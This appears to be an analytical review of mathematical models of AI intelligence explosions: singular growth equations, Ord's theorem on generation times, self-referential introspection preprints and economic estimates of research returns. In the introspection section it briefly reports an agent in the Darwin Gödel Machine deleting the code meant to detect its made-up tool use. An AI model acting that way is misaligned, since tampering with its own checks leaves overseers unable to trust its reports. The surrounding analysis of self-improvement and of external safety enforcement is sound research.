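- If p is below 1, the right-hand side rises in a straight line, so A grows as a power of time. With p = ½, for example, growth is quadratic. It never stops, but every exponential eventually overtakes it.
- If p is exactly 1, the original equation is that of compound interest, and A = A₀e^(kt).
- If p is above 1, then 1 − p is negative and the right-hand side falls, reaching zero at a finite time. The left-hand side is now 1/Aᵖ⁻¹, which approaches zero only as A approaches infinity. Growth is therefore singular.

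With A₀ = 1 and k = 1, the equation gives these values:

| Growth exponent | Time 1 | Time 5 | Time 9 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.3 | 30.3 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 57.7 | 613 | never |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 8,103 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 10 billion | time 10 |

For any p above 1, the asymptote comes at time 1/(p − 1), so with p = 1.01 it comes at time 100.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If only humans add to knowledge, and do so at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = 1 + V, and computer speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth looks like ordinary progress for most of that time, and computers still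 contribute less than 1% as much as humans five units of time before the asymptote.

Moravec himself thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. Hal Finney objected more broadly to this kind of model in a post quoted in Hanson's mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999). He argued that diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers would keep knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power.

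Moravec found, however, that a much weaker link between V and W also produces a singularity. Growth is exponential when V = W and singular when V = W², but he did not know at which exponent between 1 and 2 it becomes singular. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the equation for exponents just above 1 and shows that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only at 1.

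Finney's objection is therefore really about the value of p. Economists usually approach it through a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1.

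Now let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A be their computational efficiency. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so L is proportional to A and p becomes 1 + λ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, automation raises p from 0.6 to 1.2. Growth in this model is singular if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort (r) are above 1.

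This derivation treats A as efficiency, so the amount of research labour explodes. The model adds more and more copies of the same researcher without making any of them smarter.

### Faster than exponential, but always finite

In the power-law equation, growth that is faster than exponential is always singular. This is a peculiarity of power laws. Toby Ord, of Oxford University, showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) what happens when any function f can link capability to progress:

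dA/dt = f(A), with f(A) above zero at every level from A₀ upwards

At level A, the system improves at the rate f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every gain from A₀ to infinity gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from A = 1, the integral equals 1. For f(A) = A, with the same start, reaching level A takes time ln A, which has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date.

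If f(A) = A log A, the proportional growth rate is f(A)/A = log A, which eventually passes any fixed rate, so growth is super-exponential. But the time needed to reach level A depends on log(log A), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so A never becomes infinite. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, capability reaches 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2, 1.1 million at time 3 and a 45-digit number at time 5.

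Moravec had already found this kind of growth in 2003, and had found that squaring the logarithm makes it singular again. Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. According to Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Kurzweil found it hard to justify an exponent above 1 and thought infinite information unlikely. He used the logarithm because a network's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value rises as that number times its logarithm.

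Ord gives a similar justification for AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes slightly more because of what the others discover, total progress might be proportional to A log A. He grants that this holds only under narrow conditions, since even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make growth slower than exponential. Growth faster than exponential but short of a singularity would be mainly of theoretical interest if AI systems improved continuously.

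### Growth in separate steps

AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, puts it to work on the next one, and sees the benefit only when that next one is in use. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but in AI development one trip around the loop can take months.

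The stepwise version of dA/dt = f(A) is:

next A = A + f(A)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the stepwise version gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, and then more than 3 million. Each term is the previous term plus its square, so every term is finite. The continuous equation with the same f diverges at time 1, when the stepwise version has reached only 2.

The difference comes from how often gains compound. Dividing the first unit of time into ten steps, each adding a tenth of A², brings capability at time 1 to 6.1 instead of 2. This value rises without limit as the steps shrink. A continuous equation assumes that each improvement immediately starts producing further improvements.

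With steps of fixed length, growth cannot be singular: capability stays finite at every finite time, whatever the function f. Capability still grows super-exponentially if f grows faster than linearly in A. Almost any strong feedback therefore produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, which required a carefully chosen f in continuous time.

### Ord's theorem

The length of the steps may also change, since better AI systems might complete the next loop sooner. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let each loop add some finite, positive amount to capability. Ord's theorem states:

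Growth is singular if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum.

To prove the "if" part, suppose that both conditions hold, and let S be the sum of the generation times. Because the improvements add up to infinity, capability passes any given finite level after a finite number of loops. Those loops take less than S in total, because more loops follow them. Capability therefore passes every finite level before time S, which is what singular growth means.

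For the "only if" part, suppose first that the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many loops fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. Suppose instead that the improvements have a finite sum. Capability then never exceeds its starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many loops. In either case growth is not singular.

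Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, loop n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability by 2^A. The times add up to infinity (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …), so growth is not singular. In the second, loop n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to capability. The times add up to about 100.6 and the improvements add up to infinity, so growth is singular.

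Whether a system is labelled singular can mean little in practice. If both systems start at 1, the non-singular one reaches a capability with 620 digits after four loops, at about time 2, when the singular one is at about 3. One unit of time before its asymptote, the singular system has reached only about 460.

The theorem is simple when the process is viewed in steps. It adds the importance of generation time, which a continuous equation leaves out and doubling time cannot replace. Suppose that every loop takes three months and squares the system's capability, taking it from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The four loops bring one, two, four and eight doublings, so the average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, and continues towards zero. Capability still does not become infinite in finite time, because only four loops fit into a year.

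### Solomonoff's example with a floor

The clearest case of shrinking generation times is in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which considers what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists. The computing power that a dollar buys was then doubling about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that this rate depends on the size of the computer science community, so a community twice as large would bring the next doubling in two years.

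Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on faster chips, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Both conditions of the theorem hold, so growth is singular. The times add up to four years, and speed eventually exceeds any limit because it keeps doubling.

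Solomonoff's own equations are more detailed. Let c be the size of the research community, humans and machines together, with the original human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then:

dc/dt = Rx, and x grows at the rate Ac

The constant A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years when c is 1. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes c reach infinity in a finite time, and the amount of spending affects only the date. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. At that rate, c becomes infinite after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21½.

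Solomonoff wrote that the infinities usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and that the doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. For the 11-year case, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. But in his equations, c passes 100 only about six weeks before it becomes infinite, so the forecast relies on the equations almost up to the point where he expected them to fail.

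Chip development also depends on more than the speed of the researchers. Factories take time to build, and each doubling has needed more labour and money than the one before. Suppose that, for such reasons, no loop in the simple series can take less than three months:

| Time | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 |
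| 4 years | infinite | 32 |
| 5 years | no value | 512 |
| 6 years | no value | 8,192 |

The two columns agree until three months before the asymptote. After that, speed with the floor doubles every three months, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. If each loop instead added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If each loop multiplied speed by a larger factor than the last, growth would remain super-exponential, but without an asymptote.

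Some floor on the duration of these loops seems almost certain. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from decades for developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method, to months for training a model and seconds for revising a harness. The very short loops don't undermine the argument because, as Ord points out, each covers only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research. A system that keeps redesigning its harness around an unchanged model would therefore probably soon run out of improvements.

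The theorem is proved, but the floor is a reasonable judgment about training runs, experiments and factories, and no growth equation can determine its length. A floor of a year and a floor of an hour both rule out singular growth, but progress over a decade would be very different under each. Ord also warns that a steady speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. Research at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

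### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Whether these equations predict a runaway can depend on the scale used to measure capability, as with Chalmers's proportionality thesis. CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. As Yudkowsky noted, playing strength in chess rose only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, intelligence might improve at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so it would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

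Ord points out that Elo, the usual rating scale in chess, is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady gain in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Nothing about chess makes either Elo or odds the correct scale.

The same holds for CITP's equation. If dI/dt = log I, then I eventually grows roughly as t log t, which is barely faster than linear. But if we measure e^I instead, the growth overtakes every exponential.

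Whether growth is *singular* depends less on the scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, and vice versa. CITP's equation is not singular on either scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Growth that is singular on one measure is always singular on any similar measure.

Many measures of AI are not similar in this sense, and one of them may become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, and that this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. The length of task that it completes half the time is then:

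| Month | Chance of a mistake per hour | Length of task completed half the time | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 hours | 99% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 139 hours | 99.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 693 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The third column is singular, although the system has only gone from making few mistakes to making none. METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kind of work in METR's tests with perfect reliability but still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind, or solve them with far less computing power.

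Physicists make a similar distinction between the infinities in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Decades later, they traced the infinity at the edge to the choice of coordinates, but no change of coordinates removes the one at the centre.

Efficiency can also rise without a matching rise in ability. Even unlimited computing power might not make present AI systems good at work whose results no verifier can reliably score. A full explosion in efficiency could therefore still leave people better than AI at some kinds of research.

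### Ceilings and phases

Few people who use singular models expect anything to become infinite. Sandberg describes economists who therefore accept only growth equations that stay finite at all times, which excludes every p above 1. He objects that a model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, which mark the limits of the theory, but it is still useful elsewhere.

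A ceiling can be added to a singular equation to see how much difference it makes. (The factor in brackets slows growth as A approaches 1,000.)

dA/dt = A² × (1 − A/1,000)

Without the ceiling, capability starts at 1, reaches 100 at time 0.990 and becomes infinite at time 1. With the ceiling, it reaches 100 at time 0.995 and 990 at time 1.01, then levels off. The equation without the ceiling therefore approximates most of the rise well, even though it wrongly predicts infinite capability. But measurements taken before capability reaches 10 would hardly reveal the ceiling, because it delays growth by only about 0.002 up to that point.

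The height of the ceiling matters more than whether there is one, and Ord distinguishes several kinds. Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments to learn facts and cannot predict every chaotic system. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below what a different kind of algorithm could do on the same chip. The available training data may also lack what some skills require. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these limits, so the resulting system need not be close to perfect.

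Ord combines a ceiling with a floor under the generation time to get a growth curve in four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability nears its ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

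This scenario is not a forecast, and it assumes that each loop improves capability by the same proportion until the ceiling begins to limit improvement. But it shows how a singular equation might fit the second phase well and then fail while capability was still rising quickly.

### What a finite record can settle

Whether growth is singular depends on the growth rate at every level of capability up to infinity, but any record of real progress covers a limited range. Suppose progress has followed dA/dt = A² while capability rose from 1 to 100. Growth is singular if the same relation holds above 100, but becomes exponential if the rate above that level is 100A, and the record is consistent with both. Researchers could also measure p below 1 today in a system where a later discovery raises it.

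Rising growth rates also do not show that a measure will become infinite at a finite date. In Ord's example, a measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but finite at every date.

Human population provides the longest test of a singular equation on real data. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, population grows in proportion to its square, because more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. This is the growth equation with p = 2. Sandberg reports that several authors found a good fit between the historical record and a curve on which population becomes infinite at a definite date. Observed population stopped following the curve in about 1970. One later author kept the square law but removed the infinity by including the limits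 of human reproduction, which act much like a minimum generation time.

Even a good fit may not identify the right equation. Robin Hanson found that estimates of world output over the last two million years fit a sequence of three exponential periods better than a single curve heading for infinity. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first period, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. On this description, the growth rate was roughly steady within each period and rose in two rapid changes between them. If Hanson's description is right, anyone forecasting further acceleration has to ask what would start a fourth period, rather than expect the same cause to continue, as they would after fitting one smooth curve.

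Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a p below 1 as some evidence against. The evidence is weakest near the threshold, where small measurement errors reverse the prediction. He also suggests collecting other evidence, such as whether p is rising or falling and how far generation times could shrink. Leading AI companies could report how long each loop takes, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If successive generations took 12, 9, 8 and 7.8 months, the loop time would probably be near its minimum, however impressive the latest model was.

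## Threshold theorems about information and self-reference

Growth equations represent an AI system as a single number. Two recent models instead describe a threshold inside the system. In the Noise-to-Meaning model, a system starts to grow without limit once it feeds enough information back into its own memory. The *introspection threshold* is the claim that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate itself. Both models come from preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed.

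### The Noise-to-Meaning model

Imagine an agent that keeps a notebook. At each step it reads the notebook, writes a new passage and adds the passage to the notebook. Ando's Noise-to-Meaning model (2025) describes a loop of this kind:

C(t+1) = U(C(t), Ψ(n, C(t)))

C is the *context*, everything in the notebook. The operator Ψ turns the context and random noise, n, into a "meaning", which for a language model is the next passage of text. The rule U then updates the context. Ω measures the amount of information in each meaning.

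According to the main theorem, once the size of the context passes a threshold, Γ, it grows without limit. The proof needs two assumptions:

1. Every update enlarges the context by at least δ × Ω, where δ is a fixed positive number.
2. Above the threshold, every new meaning has an Ω of at least Γ.

Each step above the threshold therefore adds at least δΓ, and k steps add at least kδΓ, which grows without limit as k increases. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. Savings would also grow past any limit if someone added at least £5 every week and never withdrew any.

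The theorem guarantees only linear growth. Suppose Γ is 100, δ is ½ and the context has reached 101. Each step then adds at least 50, which is a 50% increase at first but only about 0.1% after 1,000 steps. Linear growth corresponds to an exponent p of 0 in the growth equation. The context would grow faster if the passages became richer as the notebook filled up, but that is an extra assumption.

Growth may be even slower when measured in time instead of steps. Ando assumes that the computation per step rises roughly with the square of the context's size. If the context grows at the guaranteed minimum rate on fixed hardware, the kth step takes time proportional to k², so the first k steps take time proportional to k³. Reaching a context ten times as large then takes about a thousand times as long. Ando nevertheless claims in a corollary that the context "diverges" within a finite number of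 steps. In the example, the corollary's formula gives one step, after which the guaranteed size is 151.

Ando presents a different assumption as essential, that Ψ is *injective*, so different noise always produces a different meaning. The proof of unlimited growth doesn't use this assumption. An agent that writes the same passage every time also fills its notebook, as long as the passage contains enough information. Ando's suggestion that users could stop the growth by removing the randomness from a model's choice of words therefore doesn't follow.

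Injectivity matters for another theorem, which shows that the context never stops changing. But a context can keep changing without growing. In Ando's smallest example, the context is a single bit, which is replaced by a new random bit at every step.

The threshold is also doubtful, because the first assumption applies below Γ as well. If Γ is 100 and every passage adds at least 5 units, an empty notebook passes Γ after 21 steps without any help. Another theorem states that a context that starts below the threshold stays below it, but its proof does not cover the case where a context of 98 gains 5 and reaches 103.

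### Larger contexts and better systems

Ando's main example of Ω is *compression gain*, the number of bits that a compression program saves. Repetitive text compresses best, so a page that repeats one sentence 50 times has a higher Ω than a page of new findings. A loop can therefore stay far above the threshold while producing nothing useful.

The same problem affects the extension to groups. If k agents share their outputs, each agent's context grows at least k(1 + β) times as fast as it would alone, where β expresses how much more information two outputs contain together than separately. With four agents and a β of 0.25, each context would grow at least five times as fast. Suppose a text of 1,000 bits compresses to 600, and two copies of it compress to 620. The copies have a total gain of 800 bits separately and 1,380 together, so β is about 0.7. Two agents that write the same thing therefore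 count as strongly complementary. Salvaggio complained that copies of one model tend to converge on the same tasks, but under this measure that convergence would speed up growth.

A short program meant to confirm the main theorem numerically cannot do so. Its context starts at 0, and each step replaces it with a random 0 or 1. The program adds an extra 1 only when the context exceeds 10, which never happens. Even if the context started at 11, the next value would be at most 2.

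Ando also ran the loop on Llama-3-8B, a small language model, for ten iterations on a laptop. With random word choice, the context grew by about 22 tokens per iteration and reached 218. Without randomness, it settled at 9 tokens. The test confirmed that a model can keep adding text to its own context at a steady rate, but did not measure whether the model improved.

The theorem in the Noise-to-Meaning model is about the size of the context, but *Emotion-Gradient Metacognitive RSI (Part I)* (2025), which builds on the model, credits it with proving that an agent can trigger "unbounded improvement". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, which has to remain meaningful as the system changes. The Noise-to-Meaning model contains no such criterion.

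A compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions, can improve itself and then stop, whereas the notebook grows for ever and may never improve. In an example from *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), an optimising compiler processes its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The same paper does not count linear scaling as recursive improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself.

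Nobody can currently measure Γ in a real system. Ando rates it as "medium" or "high" for several existing systems, but gives no numbers or procedure for getting them. The theorem is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it, but an experiment could show that a particular system breaks its assumptions. Most systems would. For example, Llama-3-8B has a context window of about 8,000 tokens, which the loop would fill in fewer than 400 iterations at 22 tokens per iteration. The system would then have to drop or summarise old text, which violates the first assumption.

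Ando accepts part of this and lists a cap on the context as one way to stop the growth. He also conjectures that any scalable version of the loop will either include an external brake or cross the threshold quickly. The conjecture is hard to test, because a defender could explain any stable system by pointing to a brake.

He justifies such an abstract model by arguing that researchers lacked a minimal description of self-reference that was independent of implementation details. Such a description could cover both language-model agents and hand-written programs, and wouldn't require the proofs of improvement that a Gödel machine needs. The aim is reasonable, but without the implementation details, nothing in the model distinguishes a useful addition to the notebook from a useless one.

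### From self-reproduction to self-simulation

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues (not the group that built the Darwin Gödel Machine), comes closer to the question of improvement. It starts from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann worked on in the late 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things can have more complex descendants. Von Neumann suggested a critical level of "complication". Below it, each generation is simpler than the last, and above it, a machine can build others at least as complex as itself.

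Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The copier duplicates the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new machine, and the controller attaches the other copy to it. Because the machine uses the blueprint both as instructions and as something to copy, the blueprint does not have to contain a complete description of itself. If the blueprint also describes an extra part, a random change to that description passes to the machine's descendants, and evolution can begin.

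Zhang and colleagues propose self-simulation as the equivalent for AI, using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. The theorem is that for any procedure f that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). For example, if f turns each program into one that prints the original program's length, then some program prints its own length.

Now let f do three things with a program:

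1. Simulate it for at most T steps. Without this limit, f might never finish.
2. Evaluate the result.
3. Modify the program's code in light of the evaluation.

By Kleene's theorem, some program does all this to its own code. Its output is a successor, which can do the same again.

Zhang and colleagues informally conjecture that AI systems below a critical level of self-modelling will level off or get worse, and that systems at or above it will make real gains in every round. Their formal claim is only that a system can sustain self-*modification* if its first version has the architecture just described, and not otherwise. They state that this does not guarantee better performance.

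### What the introspection theorems prove

One theorem shows that an introspective program can reach every possible program through a finite series of self-modifications. In the proof, the evaluator accepts everything, and the modifier stores every possible string in turn until it reaches the target program's code, which it then installs. A target 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, could take around 10³⁰¹ steps. The theorem doesn't show that the program tends to improve, because the reachable programs include all the useless ones.

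The theorem also depends on someone choosing a suitable modifier. The paper defines each step as running the modifier that the program already contains, so a program whose modifier returns the code unchanged has the required architecture but never changes.

A second theorem gives the converse, that the architecture is necessary for any finite program that can work out and carry out every possible edit to itself without being given its code from outside. Such a program can make the empty edit, which means writing out its entire source. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program must store a description of its working parts and machinery that expands the description, much like von Neumann's machine.

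This argument is sound under its conditions, but those conditions exclude the systems that people are building. A coding agent can open the files that contain its code, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this exception but reply that such a system is not autonomous, because it still depends on outside support. Others define autonomy less strictly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for instance, uses "autonomous" only for systems that do much of the work with limited human direction, but these systems can still depend on human infrastructure.

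Improvement doesn't require being able to make every possible edit either. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without changing its language model's weights. A system with only partial access might eventually run out of useful changes, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

Von Neumann's example also gives the analogy less support than it needs. A bacterium carries and copies a description of itself, and its descendants can become better adapted through mutation and selection without any bacterium simulating itself or predicting a mutation's effect. If the comparison with reproduction holds, a self-description, variation and a reliable test might be enough for improvement. Zhang and colleagues place blind mutation below their threshold because the system does not compute the changes itself. That fits their definition, but it does not show that a lineage that changes this way must get worse.

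They also prove that their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine when its evaluator is a proof checker and its modifier is a proof searcher. The Gödel machine's optimality theorem therefore applies to this version of the program, but, like a Gödel machine, it may never rewrite itself.

Zhang and colleagues' most practical conclusion is that a self-modifying program's safety rules are secure only if something outside the program's reach enforces them, such as separate hardware or human oversight. A program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safety rule in that code, and the part that enforces the rule. The advice seems sensible whether or not an introspection threshold exists, because one of the Darwin machine's agents had already deleted the code meant to detect its made-up tool use.

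### Whether the introspection threshold can be tested

Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments. They reviewed published studies of four abilities that an introspective system should have, and judged present language models on each:

| Ability | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Modelling its own abilities and limits | partial |
| Predicting its own behaviour | weak |
| Detecting its own errors | unreliable |
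| Using this knowledge to modify itself | shallow |

The studies conflict on whether models have any special access to themselves. Binder and others found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first. Song and others tested 21 models on language judgments and found no such advantage. They concluded that apparent self-knowledge came from similarities between models in general.

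The paper also gives structural reasons to doubt that language models introspect fully. A model's weights take up far more space than it can read at once, and there is no evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. A single pass through a standard model allows only a limited amount of step-by-step computation, although the model can partly get around this by writing out its reasoning. Despite these limits, an agent could still run a program that opens a file of weights and trains them further. It would change the weights without reading them, much as human engineers do.

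These arguments don't give the threshold a value. Zhang and colleagues say that no single measure of a language model's complexity exists, and they leave open whether the change at the threshold would be sudden or gradual. They regard the tendency of self-improvement loops to level off as consistent with their view, but the loops may level off for other reasons. In R-Zero, for example, the training labels became less accurate in later rounds. Zhang and colleagues also grant that model collapse could hold back a system with a perfect model of itself.

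The informal conjecture would be cast into doubt if a system kept making substantial gains over many generations while remaining poor at predicting its own behaviour. At present, a defender could reply that the system was not improving autonomously, because it relied on outside tests or had been given its own code. The conjecture would then not apply to an AI company whose models kept speeding up its research, however long the acceleration lasted.

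A fairer test would treat self-prediction as a matter of degree. Researchers could take several models that program equally well but differ in how well they predict their own mistakes. Each would rewrite its own harness for many rounds, with the same budget and outside tests. If the better self-predictors kept improving after the others stopped, self-modelling would matter for recursive self-improvement even without a sharp threshold. If all the models stopped at about the same point, the limit would more likely lie in the tests, the harness or the underlying model.

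## Economic models fitted to research data

Economists' models of research have a threshold, and researchers can estimate where it lies from how fast software has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown. The Noise-to-Meaning and introspection models also have thresholds, but nobody knows how to measure them.

### The terms of the model

Most of these models start from Jones's 1995 equation, in which L researchers improve software efficiency, A, at a pace set by δ:

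dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Economists call this kind of growth *semi-endogenous*. Researchers inside the model produce the growth, but it stays steady only if their number keeps rising, and the cause of that increase lies outside the equation.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52% faster.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

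(dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, the same researchers improve the software at half the original percentage rate once it is four times as efficient.

Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the number of researchers therefore sustains λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, r. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2.

If AI systems do all the research, L is compute × A. With compute fixed, the growth exponent p is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, while keeping growth steady requires 1/r of a doubling. If r is above 1, the workforce grows by more than this, and progress speeds up.

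Ord calls this model something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would if that helped more than making them cheaper to run.

### Small differences in the exponents

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the results depend heavily on λ:

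| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Efficiency becomes infinite after | Rise in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 107% | never | never reached |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 7.5 years | 10 billion times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 1.7 years | 100 times |

Progress slows in the first row, where a doubled workforce gets 32% more done, and accelerates in the second, where it gets 52% more done. The rows differ in no other assumption, and few research managers could say which figure is closer for their own team.

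The last column matters more than the dates of the asymptotes, which a minimum generation time would rule out. With r = 1.2, software must become ten billion times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast, and it could easily reach a ceiling on efficiency first. With r = 2, a hundredfold gain in efficiency is enough. An estimate of r just above 1 is therefore weak support for an explosion, even if the estimate is exactly right.

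Knowing r is also not enough to calculate a date. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the asymptote is 14.7 years away instead of 7.5.

### Estimating r from past progress

When software efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β separately.

Computer chips show how the calculation works. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors report that doubling the density of chips every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was nearly 5. Ideas about chips plainly got harder to find, and r was still far above 1. (Chips also need factories, so this doesn't mean that automated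 chip research would run away.)

Other economists question the general finding that ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study in which Teresa Fort and others used more than four decades of data on American firms to examine separately how research spending leads to ideas and how ideas lead to a firm's growth. Data on spending and growth alone cannot show which of these steps has weakened, so an estimate of β based on them may reflect a problem that arises after the research is finished.

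Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the method to AI software. They took rates of progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers to measure effort. They found that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. In their model, AI systems that could do all of AI research might produce dramatically better systems within months on fixed hardware.

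Other researchers are more cautious. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that r could exceed 1, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. The estimates that Chan and his co-authors used also allowed for values of r below 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also fitted a model to AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. That conclusion alone means only that β is above zero, whereas acceleration fails if β is larger than λ.

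One reason for the spread is that nobody agrees how fast AI software improves. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that run from 1.5 to 10 times a year. They also cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors gives r:

| Yearly improvement in software | r if research effort doubles each year | r if research effort triples each year |
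|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training run, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times (main training run, largest models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3 times (main training run) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times (all software) | 1.81 | 1.14 |
| 10 times (all software) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

The figures in the first column measure different things. Some cover only the main training run, while others also include everything developers do to a model afterwards. The right figure for the equation depends on which kind of progress enlarges the AI workforce, which is a question about research rather than statistics.

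The estimate of r also depends on how effort is defined. Eth and Davidson counted people, but a researcher with ten times as many chips can run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure growth in effort as an average of the growth in people and in computing power, weighted by spending. If people account for a third of spending and double in number each year, while computing power accounts for the rest and grows 3.3-fold, effort grows 2.8-fold. If software improves threefold over the same year, r is 1.07, compared with 1.58 if only people count.

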